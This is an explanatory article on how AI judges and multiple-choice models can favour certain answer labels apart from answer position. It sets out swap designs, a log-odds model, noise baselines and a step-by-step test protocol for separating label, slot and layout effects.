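# Sensitivity of AI judges to candidate labels, apart from position

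## What is a candidate label, and why does swapping the order not test it?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of other language models. Researchers use AI judges when no simple program can mark the work and paying people to read every answer would cost too much, for example to decide which of two chatbots gave more helpful advice. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) divides judging into pointwise judging, which scores one item at a time; pairwise judging, which picks the better of two; and listwise judging, which ranks a list.

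When an AI judge compares answers, the prompt identifies each candidate with a label, such as "A" and "B", "1" and "2", or "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The label ordinarily has no bearing on quality, since the prompt's writer assigns it and the answer under "A" would be just as good under "B". A judge may still favor one label over another. The standard check on a judge is to swap the order of the two answers, but this also swaps their labels, so it can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of position.

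### The parts of a comparison

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full text of a pairwise prompt. The prompt contains an instruction to be impartial, the user's question, and the two answers under the headings "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. In the study, strong judges such as GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

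An invented prompt, much shorter, has the same parts:

```
Which answer is better? Reply with "A" or "B" only.

Question: Why is the sky blue?

Answer A: Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light.

Answer B: The sky reflects the colour of the sea.
```

| | Upper answer | Lower answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Air scatters blue light..." | "The sky reflects..." |
| Slot (place in the order) | first | second |
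| Label (identifier printed beside it) | "A" | "B" |
| Verdict token (what the judge outputs to choose it) | "A" | "B" |

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, often a word or a piece of one. Evaluators can get the verdict in two ways. They can let the judge write its reply and have a program look for the letter. Or, if they have access to the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token before it writes anything, they can compare those for "A" and "B". Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used both methods on exam questions in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. For open models, they took the option letter with the highest probability. For gpt-3.5-turbo, whose interface did not expose probabilities, they took the first token of the reply.

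The choice of method affects what an experiment can detect. If a change in the prompt lowers the probability of "A" from 0.95 to 0.55, a judge that always writes its most probable token still writes "A", so the written verdict shows no effect.

In the sky example the label and the verdict token are the same letter, but they need not be. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, illustrate their subject with a prompt that heads the candidates "Response 1" and "Response 2", then tells the judge to choose "A" if Response 1 is better and "B" if Response 2 is better. Here the labels are numbers and the verdict tokens are letters. A judge could lean toward whatever stands under the number 1, or it could lean toward writing the letter A, and a cure for one might do nothing for the other. (The prompt is only their illustration. For the experiments they kept the original prompts of two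 benchmarks, MT-Bench and DevBench, the second of which covers software design.)

An arbitrary label should have no influence on the verdict, because the evaluator assigns it after both answers exist and could have swapped the labels without changing either answer. If swapping the labels reverses the verdict, the judge has preferred each answer once on the same evidence, and at most one of those verdicts can be right. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues apply this principle in their prompt, which tells the judge not to favour certain names of the assistants. The argument holds only for labels that carry no information, and a model's name or a file name may well carry some.

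### What the order swap measures

The slot should be equally irrelevant, and evaluators routinely check this by running each comparison twice. In the second run of the sky example, the answer about the sea comes first and the answer about scattering second. The template stays fixed, so "Answer A" still heads whichever answer comes first. This is a coupled swap, because each candidate changes its slot and its label together.

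Researchers usually report consistency, the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses the same content both times. A judge that chooses the scattering answer twice writes "A" in one run and "B" in the other. If it writes "A" both times, it has chosen different content. Some researchers instead report the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen content differs between the two runs, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists as the conflict rate.

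In an early test, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders. Claude-v1 was consistent in 23.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and GPT-4 in 65.0%. Those models are long out of date, and the test was deliberately hard. Shi and colleagues, who compared answers from different models, measured 82% for GPT-4 on MT-Bench and found that consistency generally rises as the gap in quality between the two answers widens. Consistency therefore depends on both the judge and the pairs being compared, so comparing figures from different datasets is risky.

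Inconsistency can also be random noise. A judge that chose by coin toss, with no ties allowed, would be consistent half the time and would favour nothing. To rule this out, Shi and colleagues gave their judges identical prompts repeatedly and recorded how often each judge returned its own most frequent answer. Most of the capable judges scored above 0.85, and GPT-4 scored 0.97 on both benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.75 on MT-Bench, so some of its inconsistency there may well be noise. High consistency also doesn't make a judge accurate. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues warned of this when three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%.

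Consistency is also all-or-nothing, so a slight change in preference that flips the verdict counts as much as a complete reversal. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses graded measures, the mean absolute and mean squared differences between the judgments from the two orders. Squaring gives large reversals more weight. In the pairwise tests, judging without written reasoning always lowered the mean squared difference but sometimes raised the mean absolute difference. This means it reduced extreme reversals but did not always reduce average sensitivity.

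### Why the swap leaves labels untested

Suppose one judge always writes "A" and another always picks whichever answer comes first, both regardless of what the answers say. In the original order of the sky example, both write "A", for the scattering answer. After the swap, both write "A" again, now for the answer about the sea. Their outputs match on every pair in any dataset, and both have a consistency of zero, so swapping the order cannot show whether a judge favors the letter or the position.

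The same ambiguity affects judges that do read the answers. Write a judge's preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite, so that zero means an even chance. Suppose that three influences simply add up: $q$ for how much better the scattering answer is in the judge's estimation, $s$ for the advantage of standing first, and $\ell$ for the advantage of carrying the label "A" (with "A" also serving as the verdict token). The log-odds that the judge chooses the scattering answer are then

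$$L_1 = q + s + \ell \quad \text{(original order)}, \qquad L_2 = q - s - \ell \quad \text{(after the swap)}.$$

Half the sum of the two is $q$, so averaging over both orders is a sensible correction wherever the bias comes from, at least if the influences are additive. Half the difference is $s + \ell$, and more swapped pairs will not separate $s$ from $\ell$. A judge with $s = 1$ and $\ell = 0$ produces the same data as one with $s = 0$ and $\ell = 1$.

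A judge with $s = 1$ and $\ell = -1$ favours the first slot and disfavours the letter "A" by the same amount. The two biases cancel, so swapping the order shows no bias. Replacing the letters with a neutral pair of symbols reveals the full preference for the first slot.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues raised this problem for judges in 2023. Earlier research had found that GPT-4 favoured responses from "Assistant 1", and they pointed out that nobody could tell whether this was because of the token "1" or because those responses came first. Researchers tend to use terms that obscure this ambiguity. Shi and colleagues, for example, classify two "A" verdicts in a row as a preference for the first answer and two "B" verdicts as a preference for the last. In a later version of their paper, Llama-4-Scout judged software designs from DevBench and was consistent in only 12% of comparisons, though it almost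 always repeated its verdict on identical prompts (0.98). It scored 0.88 on their scale of direction, where −1 means a judge always takes the first answer and 1 means it always takes the last. Something other than quality was deciding nearly every comparison in favour of the second answer, and it could have been either the slot or the letter "B".

*BayesJudge* (2026) still follows the convention of counting "A" in both orders as a front preference and "B" in both orders as a back preference. In its swap test on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, Claude-Haiku-4.5 showed a bias in 908 comparisons, answering "B" both times in 794 and "A" both times in one. GPT-4o-mini answered "B" both times in 273 of its 329 biased comparisons and "A" both times in 27. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 for "B" and 38 for "A", out of 142. The remaining cases fitted neither pattern.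 A result as lopsided as Claude-Haiku-4.5's is good evidence of a systematic bias, but much weaker evidence that the bias concerns position, because a preference for the letter "B" would produce the same counts.

### Selection bias and the balance of recalls

The same difficulty arises in research on multiple-choice questions, which supplied much of the vocabulary. Selection bias is a tendency to choose certain options regardless of their content, and it may come from labels, slots or both. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 exam questions in which each of the four letters was correct equally often. Llama-30B chose A in 34.6% of cases, B in 27.3%, C in 22.3% and D in 15.8%.

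Counting choices like this misleads when the correct answers are themselves unevenly spread over the letters, so they proposed a different measure. For each label, take the questions whose correct answer carries that label and compute the share that the model gets right. This share is the label's recall. The standard deviation of the recalls across labels is RStd:

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2},$$

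where $r_i$ is the recall for label $i$, $\bar r$ the mean recall and $n$ the number of labels. Zero means that the model does equally well wherever the correct answer sits. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, llama-30B scored 68.2%; at B, C and D it scored 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2%. Treated as recalls, those four figures give an RStd of about 9.7 percentage points.

With two candidates, as in pairwise judging, RStd is half the gap between the two recalls. A judge that is right 80% of the time when the better answer is labeled "A" and 60% of the time when it is labeled "B" has an RStd of 10 points. Unlike consistency, RStd requires knowing which answer is better. Errors that are equally common under both labels don't raise it, so the coin-tossing judge, whose consistency is 50%, would have an RStd near zero.

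When the letters run in their usual order, though, RStd has the same confound, because moving the correct answer to "D" also moves it to fourth place. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, which used questions from Chilean teacher examinations. They placed each correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, swapping it with the option already there, and found that some models tended to avoid the last option. They acknowledge that this approach "cannot separate token-level and positional bias", so the models may have been avoiding the letter D or the end of the list.

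In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated ten answers through fixed letters and acknowledges that this design could not show whether the models' preferences came from the letters, the displayed positions or an interaction of the two. More rotations would not have helped, because the letter E stays in fifth place under every rotation. Separating the two influences requires moving the letters out of their usual places, for instance by using four arrangements that combine both orders of the answers with both assignments of the labels.

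## How can the effect of a label be separated from the effect of a slot?

Two candidates, two labels and two slots can be arranged in four ways. Evaluators normally run only two of them, the original prompt and the coupled swap, which both have "A" above "B". The other two arrangements have "B" above "A".

| Arrangement | Upper answer | Lower answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
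| Original | A: candidate 1 | B: candidate 2 | nothing |
| Coupled swap | A: candidate 2 | B: candidate 1 | slots and labels |
| Label-only swap | B: candidate 1 | A: candidate 2 | labels |
| Order-only swap | B: candidate 2 | A: candidate 1 | slots |

In the sky example, candidate 1 is the scattering answer. The label-only swap leaves it at the top of the prompt but changes its label from "Answer A" to "Answer B". The order-only swap moves it to the bottom and keeps the label "Answer A".

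Names for these arrangements vary, so it is safer to check the printed prompt. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists the same four arrangements as the starting point for a method of correcting judges. But what it calls swapping the ID tokens (its term for labels) is the coupled swap in the table, because the candidates also change places. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "label-only" and "order-only" as the table does.

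### A model of the verdict

A small model shows what each arrangement can measure. It is a simplification for comparing designs, not a finding about how judges work. Let the log-odds that candidate 1 wins be

$$L = m + \lambda t + \sigma s + \kappa ts,$$

where $t$ is +1 if candidate 1 carries the label "A" and −1 if it carries "B", and $s$ is +1 if candidate 1 comes first and −1 if it comes second. This extends the additive model used earlier for the coupled swap. The content term is now $m$ instead of $q$, the label term $\lambda$ instead of $\ell$, and the slot term $\sigma$ instead of $s$.

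The content term $m$ is the judge's preference for candidate 1 averaged over all four arrangements, and is positive if the judge rates candidate 1 as better. The label effect $\lambda$ is positive if the judge favours whichever candidate is labelled "A", and the slot effect $\sigma$ is positive if it favours whichever comes first. If $\kappa$ is zero, relabelling a candidate from "B" to "A" without moving it raises its log-odds of being chosen by $2\lambda$.

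The layout effect $\kappa$ is multiplied by $ts$, which is +1 when "A" stands above "B" and −1 when "B" stands above "A", regardless of which candidate is where. The judge's preference for the content of candidate 1 is therefore $m + \kappa$ in the usual layout and $m - \kappa$ in the reversed one. If $\kappa$ has the same sign as $m$, the judge tells the candidates apart better in the usual layout. A judge would show this pattern if it chose the upper answer and then wrote "A" because the upper answer is usually labelled "A". In the reversed layout, "A" labels the lower answer, so the verdict would name the wrong candidate.

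The choice of which answer to call candidate 1 is arbitrary. Swapping the numbers reverses the signs of $m$ and $\kappa$ but does not change $\lambda$ or $\sigma$. An average of $\kappa$ over many pairs is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator numbers the candidates by a rule, such as always calling the better answer candidate 1.

There is a precedent for working in log-odds. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, split the log-odds of a judge's verdict into parts for the item, the judge and the testing condition. One of their conditions is a swap in answer order, after which they translate the probability back so that it refers to the same candidate as before. The model here requires the same translation, because $L$ always describes candidate 1 and never the letter "A". (Ba and colleagues also use the symbol $\kappa$, for a judge's individual reaction to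 a condition.)

### What each swap can reveal

Putting the values of $t$ and $s$ into the model gives one equation for each arrangement:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{orig}} &= m + \lambda + \sigma + \kappa \\
L_{\text{coupled}} &= m - \lambda - \sigma + \kappa \\
L_{\text{label}} &= m - \lambda + \sigma - \kappa \\
L_{\text{order}} &= m + \lambda - \sigma - \kappa
\end{aligned}$$

Half the difference between the original and the coupled swap is $\lambda + \sigma$. As in the earlier model, adding more swapped pairs cannot separate the two terms.

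Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tried to separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for elaborate wording using only pairwise verdicts. On 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every possible split between the two fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did not change that. Rendering the same content at two levels of elaboration made it possible to estimate the split. They could estimate the judge's preference for the first-shown answer from the start, because each pair appeared in both orders. But when a prompt's letters follow the order of presentation, such an estimate is the sum of the label and slot effects, $\lambda + \sigma$. Similarly, these two effects can be separated by showing the same candidate in the same slot under both labels.

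The label-only swap exchanges the letters and leaves the answers in place. Half the difference between it and the original is $\lambda + \kappa$. This excludes the slot effect but includes the layout effect, because exchanging the letters also puts "B" on top. An order-only swap also includes the layout effect, yielding $\sigma + \kappa$.

With all four arrangements there are four equations for four unknowns, and each term has its own solution:

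$$\begin{aligned}
m &= \tfrac14\,(L_{\text{orig}} + L_{\text{coupled}} + L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{order}}) \\
\lambda &= \tfrac14\,(L_{\text{orig}} - L_{\text{coupled}} - L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{order}}) \\
\sigma &= \tfrac14\,(L_{\text{orig}} - L_{\text{coupled}} + L_{\text{label}} - L_{\text{order}}) \\
\kappa &= \tfrac14\,(L_{\text{orig}} + L_{\text{coupled}} - L_{\text{label}} - L_{\text{order}})
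\end{aligned}$$

The four arrangements include two comparisons in which only the labels are swapped. The swap changes the result by $\lambda + \kappa$ when candidate 1 is on top and by $\lambda - \kappa$ when candidate 2 is on top. The average of these two changes is the label effect, $\lambda$.

### A judge that passes the usual check

Suppose a judge slightly prefers the content of candidate 1 ($m = 0.5$), favours the label "A" ($\lambda = 0.8$), disfavours the first slot just as strongly ($\sigma = -0.8$) and has no layout effect ($\kappa = 0$).

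| Arrangement | Log-odds for candidate 1 | Chance that candidate 1 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Coupled swap | 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Label-only swap | 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −1.1 | 25% |
| Order-only swap | 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.1 | 89% |

Candidate 1's chance of winning is 62% both before and after the coupled swap, so an evaluator who ran only that test would report no bias. Exchanging the two letters lowers that chance from 62% to 25% and reverses the more likely verdict. Coefficients of this size are realistic. In the fits by Xu and colleagues, the advantage of the first-shown answer was 1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

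Whether such a bias changes a written verdict depends on how close the candidates are. If $m$ is raised to 2 and nothing else changes, the judge's probability of choosing candidate 1 is 88% in the original and the coupled swap, 60% after the label-only swap and 97% after the order-only swap. A judge that always writes its most probable verdict would then pick candidate 1 all four times, even though the label effect is as large as before. The share of verdicts that a label-only swap reverses therefore depends partly on the dataset, and if one candidate is much stronger in most pairs, even a biased judge will look robust.

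The choice of scale also matters. In the first example, the labels and slots act independently in log-odds, but the average chance for candidate 1 is 62% with "A" on top and 57% with "B" on top. Comparing percentages would show a small layout effect that isn't in the model, because the same change in log-odds changes a percentage less near 0 or 100 than near 50.

### Telling a layout effect from a label effect

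A judge may have no preference for either letter or either slot, but have $m = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.6$. Candidate 1 then wins 75% of the time in the original arrangement and 48% after a label-only swap. On this one pair, the result looks just like a preference for "A". The order-only swap shows that it isn't, because candidate 1 keeps its "A" and still falls to 48%.

Averaging over a dataset can separate the two effects. A preference for "A" always helps the candidate with that letter, while a layout effect weakens the judge's preference for the better answer and so favours "A" in some pairs and "B" in others. If the better answer is on top in half the pairs, layout effects of equal size cancel out in the average label-only result, leaving $\lambda$. They do not cancel if one model's answers always go first and that model is usually the weaker one.

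Zheng, Yuan and colleagues may have found a layout effect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose the correct answer and to stick to it under coupled swaps. On PreferenceBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the trained judge was right 86.2% of the time under coupled swaps, 74.9% under label-only swaps and 74.2% under order-only swaps. Label-only and order-only swaps both print "B" on top, and they lowered accuracy by about the same amount, as $\kappa$ would predict. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the corresponding figures were 89.3%, 80.7% and 80.9%. On the other judging benchmarks, MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, accuracy differed by no more than about two points between protocols.

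Opposed label and slot preferences could also explain this result. The judge in the worked example has $\kappa = 0$ but still does worse with "B" on top, because its preferences for "A" and for the second slot cancel in the usual layout and reinforce each other in the reversed one. Training on coupled swaps alone could produce such a judge, since it rewards a small $\lambda + \sigma$ without directly constraining $\lambda$ or $\sigma$ separately. The two explanations can be distinguished by the direction of the errors, but not by accuracy. A judge with opposed preferences would lean toward one particular slot whenever "B" is on top, whereas a judge with a layout effect would make its extra errors in both directions.

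### Cheaper designs

Researchers often use designs that need fewer runs or no reversed labels. Each leaves something mixed together.

| Design | What it measures | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled swap | $\lambda + \sigma$ | label and slot |
| Label-only swap in one order | $\lambda + \kappa$ | label and layout |
| Labels shuffled over slots, one run per pair | average $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ over many pairs | effects within any single pair |
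| Labels removed | slot effect under a new answer format | label and answer format |
| Different symbols | difference between two label effects | label effect common to both sets |
| Identical candidates, "A" on top | $\lambda + \sigma$ where content is equal | label and slot |
| All four arrangements | $m$, $\lambda$, $\sigma$, $\kappa$ | printed label and verdict token |

**Shuffling labels over slots.** For each pair, the evaluator randomly assigns the labels to the slots and runs the prompt once. If the order of the candidates is also random, label and slot are unrelated across the dataset, and a regression can estimate the average effect of each. These estimates are less precise than those from the four-arrangement design, because each pair is run in only one arrangement and differences in content between pairs add noise. If the candidates stay in a fixed order, the slot effect can't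 be separated from the effect of content, and the label effect can't be separated from the effect of layout.

Removing the labels eliminates any preference for a label, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the slot, because the judge still has to indicate its choice and the method it uses can affect the result. If it writes "first" or "second", those words are also verdict tokens, and it may favor one of them. Copying out the winning answer takes longer and may introduce errors. If the evaluator instead compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two full texts, the result also depends on their length and how common their phrasing is. A change in bias after the labels are removed, as in the experiment that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues ran on exam questions, may therefore come from the missing labels or from the new way of answering.

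**Replacing the symbols.** An evaluator can repeat the coupled swap with "X" and "Y" in place of "A" and "B". If the slot effect stays the same, the difference between the two results is the difference between the two label effects. This difference will be zero if the judge favours "A" over "B" and "X" over "Y" to the same degree, even though the judge is biased under both sets. The slot effect may not stay the same, however. An unusual symbol may also make it harder for the judge to connect its choice to a candidate, which would weaken $m$ and make every bias look more important by comparison.

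**Comparing identical candidates.** If both answers are the same text, $m$ is zero. So is $\kappa$, because exchanging the numbers of the two candidates would reverse its sign but changes nothing when they are identical. A single run with "A" on top then measures $\lambda + \sigma$, which takes two runs with a coupled swap. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues with the same title), gave five judges 50 such pairs and allowed ties. The share of "A" verdicts minus the share of "B" verdicts was at most 0.04 in size for every judge, or two verdicts in 50. Soumik argues that any preference between identical answers must be positional, and concludes that position bias has become negligible. But the preference could equally be for a letter, and a score near zero could result from opposite letter and slot preferences that cancel.

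The tie option is a further problem. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that judges always returned a tie for two identical answers but often gave contradictory verdicts on pairs that were merely similar. Recognising a duplicate is easy and shows little about what happens when a judge has to choose. A better version of the test forbids ties and runs each identical pair twice, once with "A" on top and once with "B" on top. The log-odds that the upper answer wins are $\sigma + \lambda$ in one run and $\sigma - \lambda$ in the other, so two runs are enough to separate the effect of the slot ($\sigma$) from that of the label ($\lambda$). The result applies only to pairs with no difference in quality, and an evaluator would have to check that it carries over to real pairs.

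If the judge names its choice by the candidate's label, even the full design can't separate the effect of the printed label from the judge's preference for writing a particular letter. The printed "A" and the written "A" always go to the same candidate, so $\lambda$ includes both effects. Separating them requires varying a third factor, which candidate each verdict letter refers to. The prompt can head the candidates "1" and "2" and ask for the verdict "A" or "B", with "A" meaning candidate 1 in half the runs and candidate 2 in the other half. This doubles the number of arrangements to eight.

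### How much a verdict changes when nothing changes

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so some verdicts will change after a label-only swap even if labels have no effect. An evaluator needs to know how many verdicts change for this reason. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token every time, does not remove the problem for judges that run on a cloud service.

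Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often four judges changed their verdicts between identical runs. Each judge compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts. It made each comparison ten times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the chance that two runs of the same comparison give different verdicts, counting a change to or from a tie.

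| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | run not completed |

No single threshold separates a label effect from noise for every judge, and the baseline has to come from the same judge on the same pairs. If a label-only swap changed 5% of verdicts on Arena-Hard, that would be no more than ordinary noise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it would be almost 40 times the ordinary noise and strong evidence that the swap had an effect.

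The noise is also uneven across pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari thinks these are mostly close calls, where a small label effect would also change the verdict. A noise baseline measured on easy pairs would therefore be too low for a test on hard ones.

These figures are probably underestimates, because Ayyagari did not turn off caching, so providers may have returned stored replies instead of running the model again. Differences in caching could also explain part of the gap between judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the smallest reasoning budget that the service allows, and a larger one might make it more or less consistent. Ayyagari lists likely causes of the variation, such as rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, but did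 not test them.

Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate gives a quantity with a simple meaning. Let $p$ be the chance that candidate 1 wins under the original labels and $p'$ its chance after the label-only swap. With ties excluded and independent runs, the chance that one run of each disagree is $p(1-p') + p'(1-p)$. The average chance that two runs of the same arrangement disagree is $p(1-p) + p'(1-p')$. The difference between them is

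$$(p - p')^2.$$

A label effect that moves a candidate from 60% to 50% thus adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, which would be hard to detect within Gemini 2.5 Pro's five points of noise. Checking which direction the verdicts moved is a more sensitive test than counting flips, since noise should push as many toward "A" as toward "B".

Repeated runs are also the right control for any correction that averages over arrangements, because averaging ten verdicts reduces noise even if all ten come from the same prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses this control with judges that score answers on a five-point rubric, comparing ten balanced orderings of the score options with ten repeats of the usual ordering. Balancing improved agreement with human raters in 8 of 12 comparisons and gave no clear result in the other 4. The gains were mostly in the most strongly biased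 judges.

### A test protocol

The following procedure tests one judge with one prompt. With 400 pairs, four arrangements and five runs of each, it takes 8,000 calls.

1. Choose the pairs. They should resemble the judge's real work and include plenty of close calls. As a guide to size, Soumik could detect differences in agreement of about 4 to 5 percentage points with 400 comparisons. Where a human preference or a known answer exists, call the better answer candidate 1, and put it on top in half of the original prompts.

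2. Write the four prompts for each pair. Change only the labels and the order of the answers. Leave the instructions alone, including the sequence in which they mention "A" and "B", and make sure that they never call "A" the first answer.

3. Fix the settings. Record the model version, temperature and reasoning budget, and turn off caching if the provider allows it. Have the judge return its verdict in a fixed field instead of searching its prose for a letter. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts were unreadable, and a fixed field all but eliminated the failures.

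4. Run every prompt at least five times, which is the minimum that Ayyagari recommends, and mix the arrangements so that a change in the service affects all of them alike. Five runs are too few to judge a single pair. A candidate that loses all five could still have a true chance of winning of up to about 45%. If the judge answers without written reasoning and its token probabilities are available, record those as well. After written reasoning they are less useful, because the text has often settled the verdict by then.

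5. Translate each verdict from a letter into a candidate. Count ties separately. If there are many, repeat the test with ties forbidden, since a tie can conceal a preference.

6. Calculate the noise baseline, which is the share of disagreements between runs of the same prompt. Do this separately for each arrangement, because a judge may be less steady when "B" is on top.

7. Estimate the effects. With token probabilities, rescale those of "A" and "B" to add up to one, convert them to log-odds for candidate 1 and apply the four formulas to each pair. With written verdicts, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether candidate 1 wins from $t$, $s$ and $ts$, with a separate baseline for each pair. Soumik used a regression of this type, a mixed-effects model, to compare corrections. Obtain the margins of error by resampling whole pairs, since runs of the same pair are not independent evidence.

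8. Check the direction by hand. Take the majority verdict for each prompt and find the pairs in which the label-only swap changed the winner. Count how many gave "A" both times and how many gave "B" both times. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, compares the two counts. With 40 pairs for "A" and 10 for "B", the statistic is $(|40-10|-1)^2/50 = 16.8$, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Noise alone should split the pairs about evenly, and so should a layout effect if the better answer was on top half the time.

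9. If there is a label effect, find out which symbol carries it. Keep "A" and "B" beside the candidates but ask for the verdict as "X" or "Y", and alternate which of the two stands for which label. An effect that persists comes from the printed label. If it vanishes, the likelier source is the letter that the judge had to write.

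## What has research on multiple-choice questions found about labels?

Like a judging prompt, a multiple-choice question lists labelled options in a fixed order, and the model replies by naming one. It also has a known right answer, which makes recall and RStd easy to calculate. Researchers therefore worked on separating the effects of labels from those of position in multiple-choice questions first.

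The best-known finding, from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, is that labels matter more than position. They tested models from 2023 and earlier. Later studies confirm that labels can matter a great deal, but whether they matter more than position depends on the model, how it has to reply, how hard the questions are and what the researchers measure.

### The case for labels

Zheng and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families. They used three benchmarks. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning with five options instead of four.

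They considered two explanations for selection bias. A model might give extra probability to a certain letter before taking the options into account, which they call token bias, or it might favour a certain place in the list, which they call position bias. They ran two experiments to tell these apart.

In the first, they left the options in place and shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every slot about equally often, so shuffling should remove any imbalance in recall between letters that comes from a preference for certain slots. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd fell only slightly, from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points.

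In the second experiment they removed the letters altogether, and RStd fell to 1.0. They also tried other sets of labels. These are the zero-shot results for gpt-3.5-turbo, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Labels | RStd, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B/C/D | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| A/B/C/D, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
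| (A)/(B)/(C)/(D) | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5% | 82.4% |
| a/b/c/d | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0% | 83.1% |
| 1/2/3/4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8% | 82.3% |
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% | 84.9% |

Zheng and colleagues found no remarkable reduction in selection bias with any of the alternative symbols. However, RStd, their measure of this bias, was more than twice as high with bracketed letters as with digits. The model, the questions and the answer positions were the same, so position alone cannot explain the difference.

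Most of the differences in RStd on ARC-Challenge could be noise. Its test set has fewer than 1,200 questions, so a model with no bias would still show an RStd of about 1.8 by chance. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which lowers the chance figure to about 0.7, so an RStd of 1.0 on MMLU is close to no bias.

The favoured letters varied from model to model. On a sample of 1,000 questions, llama-30B chose A most often, while gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often (32.3%) and D least often (19.6%). Even models from the same family, trained on the same data, did not all favour the same letter. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that one letter marks the right answer more often in the training data. Each model's preference was moderately stable across subjects, but worked examples could change it. Without examples, llama-30B avoided C, but with five it favoured C.

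### What the two experiments leave open

The shuffling experiment is good evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo had a label effect, but it provides little evidence about the size of the slot effect. RStd measures how much recall varies between letters, and shuffling spreads each slot evenly over the letters, so a model could strongly favour the last slot without raising this RStd. Sorting the same replies by slot would reveal such a preference, but the published figure sorts them by letter.

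Shuffling also made the questions harder to answer, lowering accuracy by 3.3 points on MMLU and 4.0 on ARC. A model's bias toward particular letters may grow when it is less certain of the content, in which case the figure of 5.1 overstates the label effect in an ordinary prompt. Zheng and colleagues extend their findings on removing letters to the other models, but not their findings on shuffling.

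Removing the letters also changes the form of the reply, which is the weakness described earlier. Without letters, gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options' texts, adjusted for length. If a model favours the last slot only when it has to translate its choice into a letter, this experiment would make that preference for a position look like a preference for a label.

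Averaged over the 20 models, the new reply format lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU, 2.9 on ARC and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. When the prompt contained five worked examples, accuracy rose instead, by 4.0 points on CommonsenseQA, so the models probably needed to be shown what kind of reply to give.

Removing the letters also left plenty of bias in some models. RStd on MMLU fell in 18 of the 20, but by very different amounts:

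| Model | RStd with letters | RStd without letters |
|---|---|---|
| llama-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| vicuna-v1.3-13B | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| llama-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| falcon-40B | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 4.9 |

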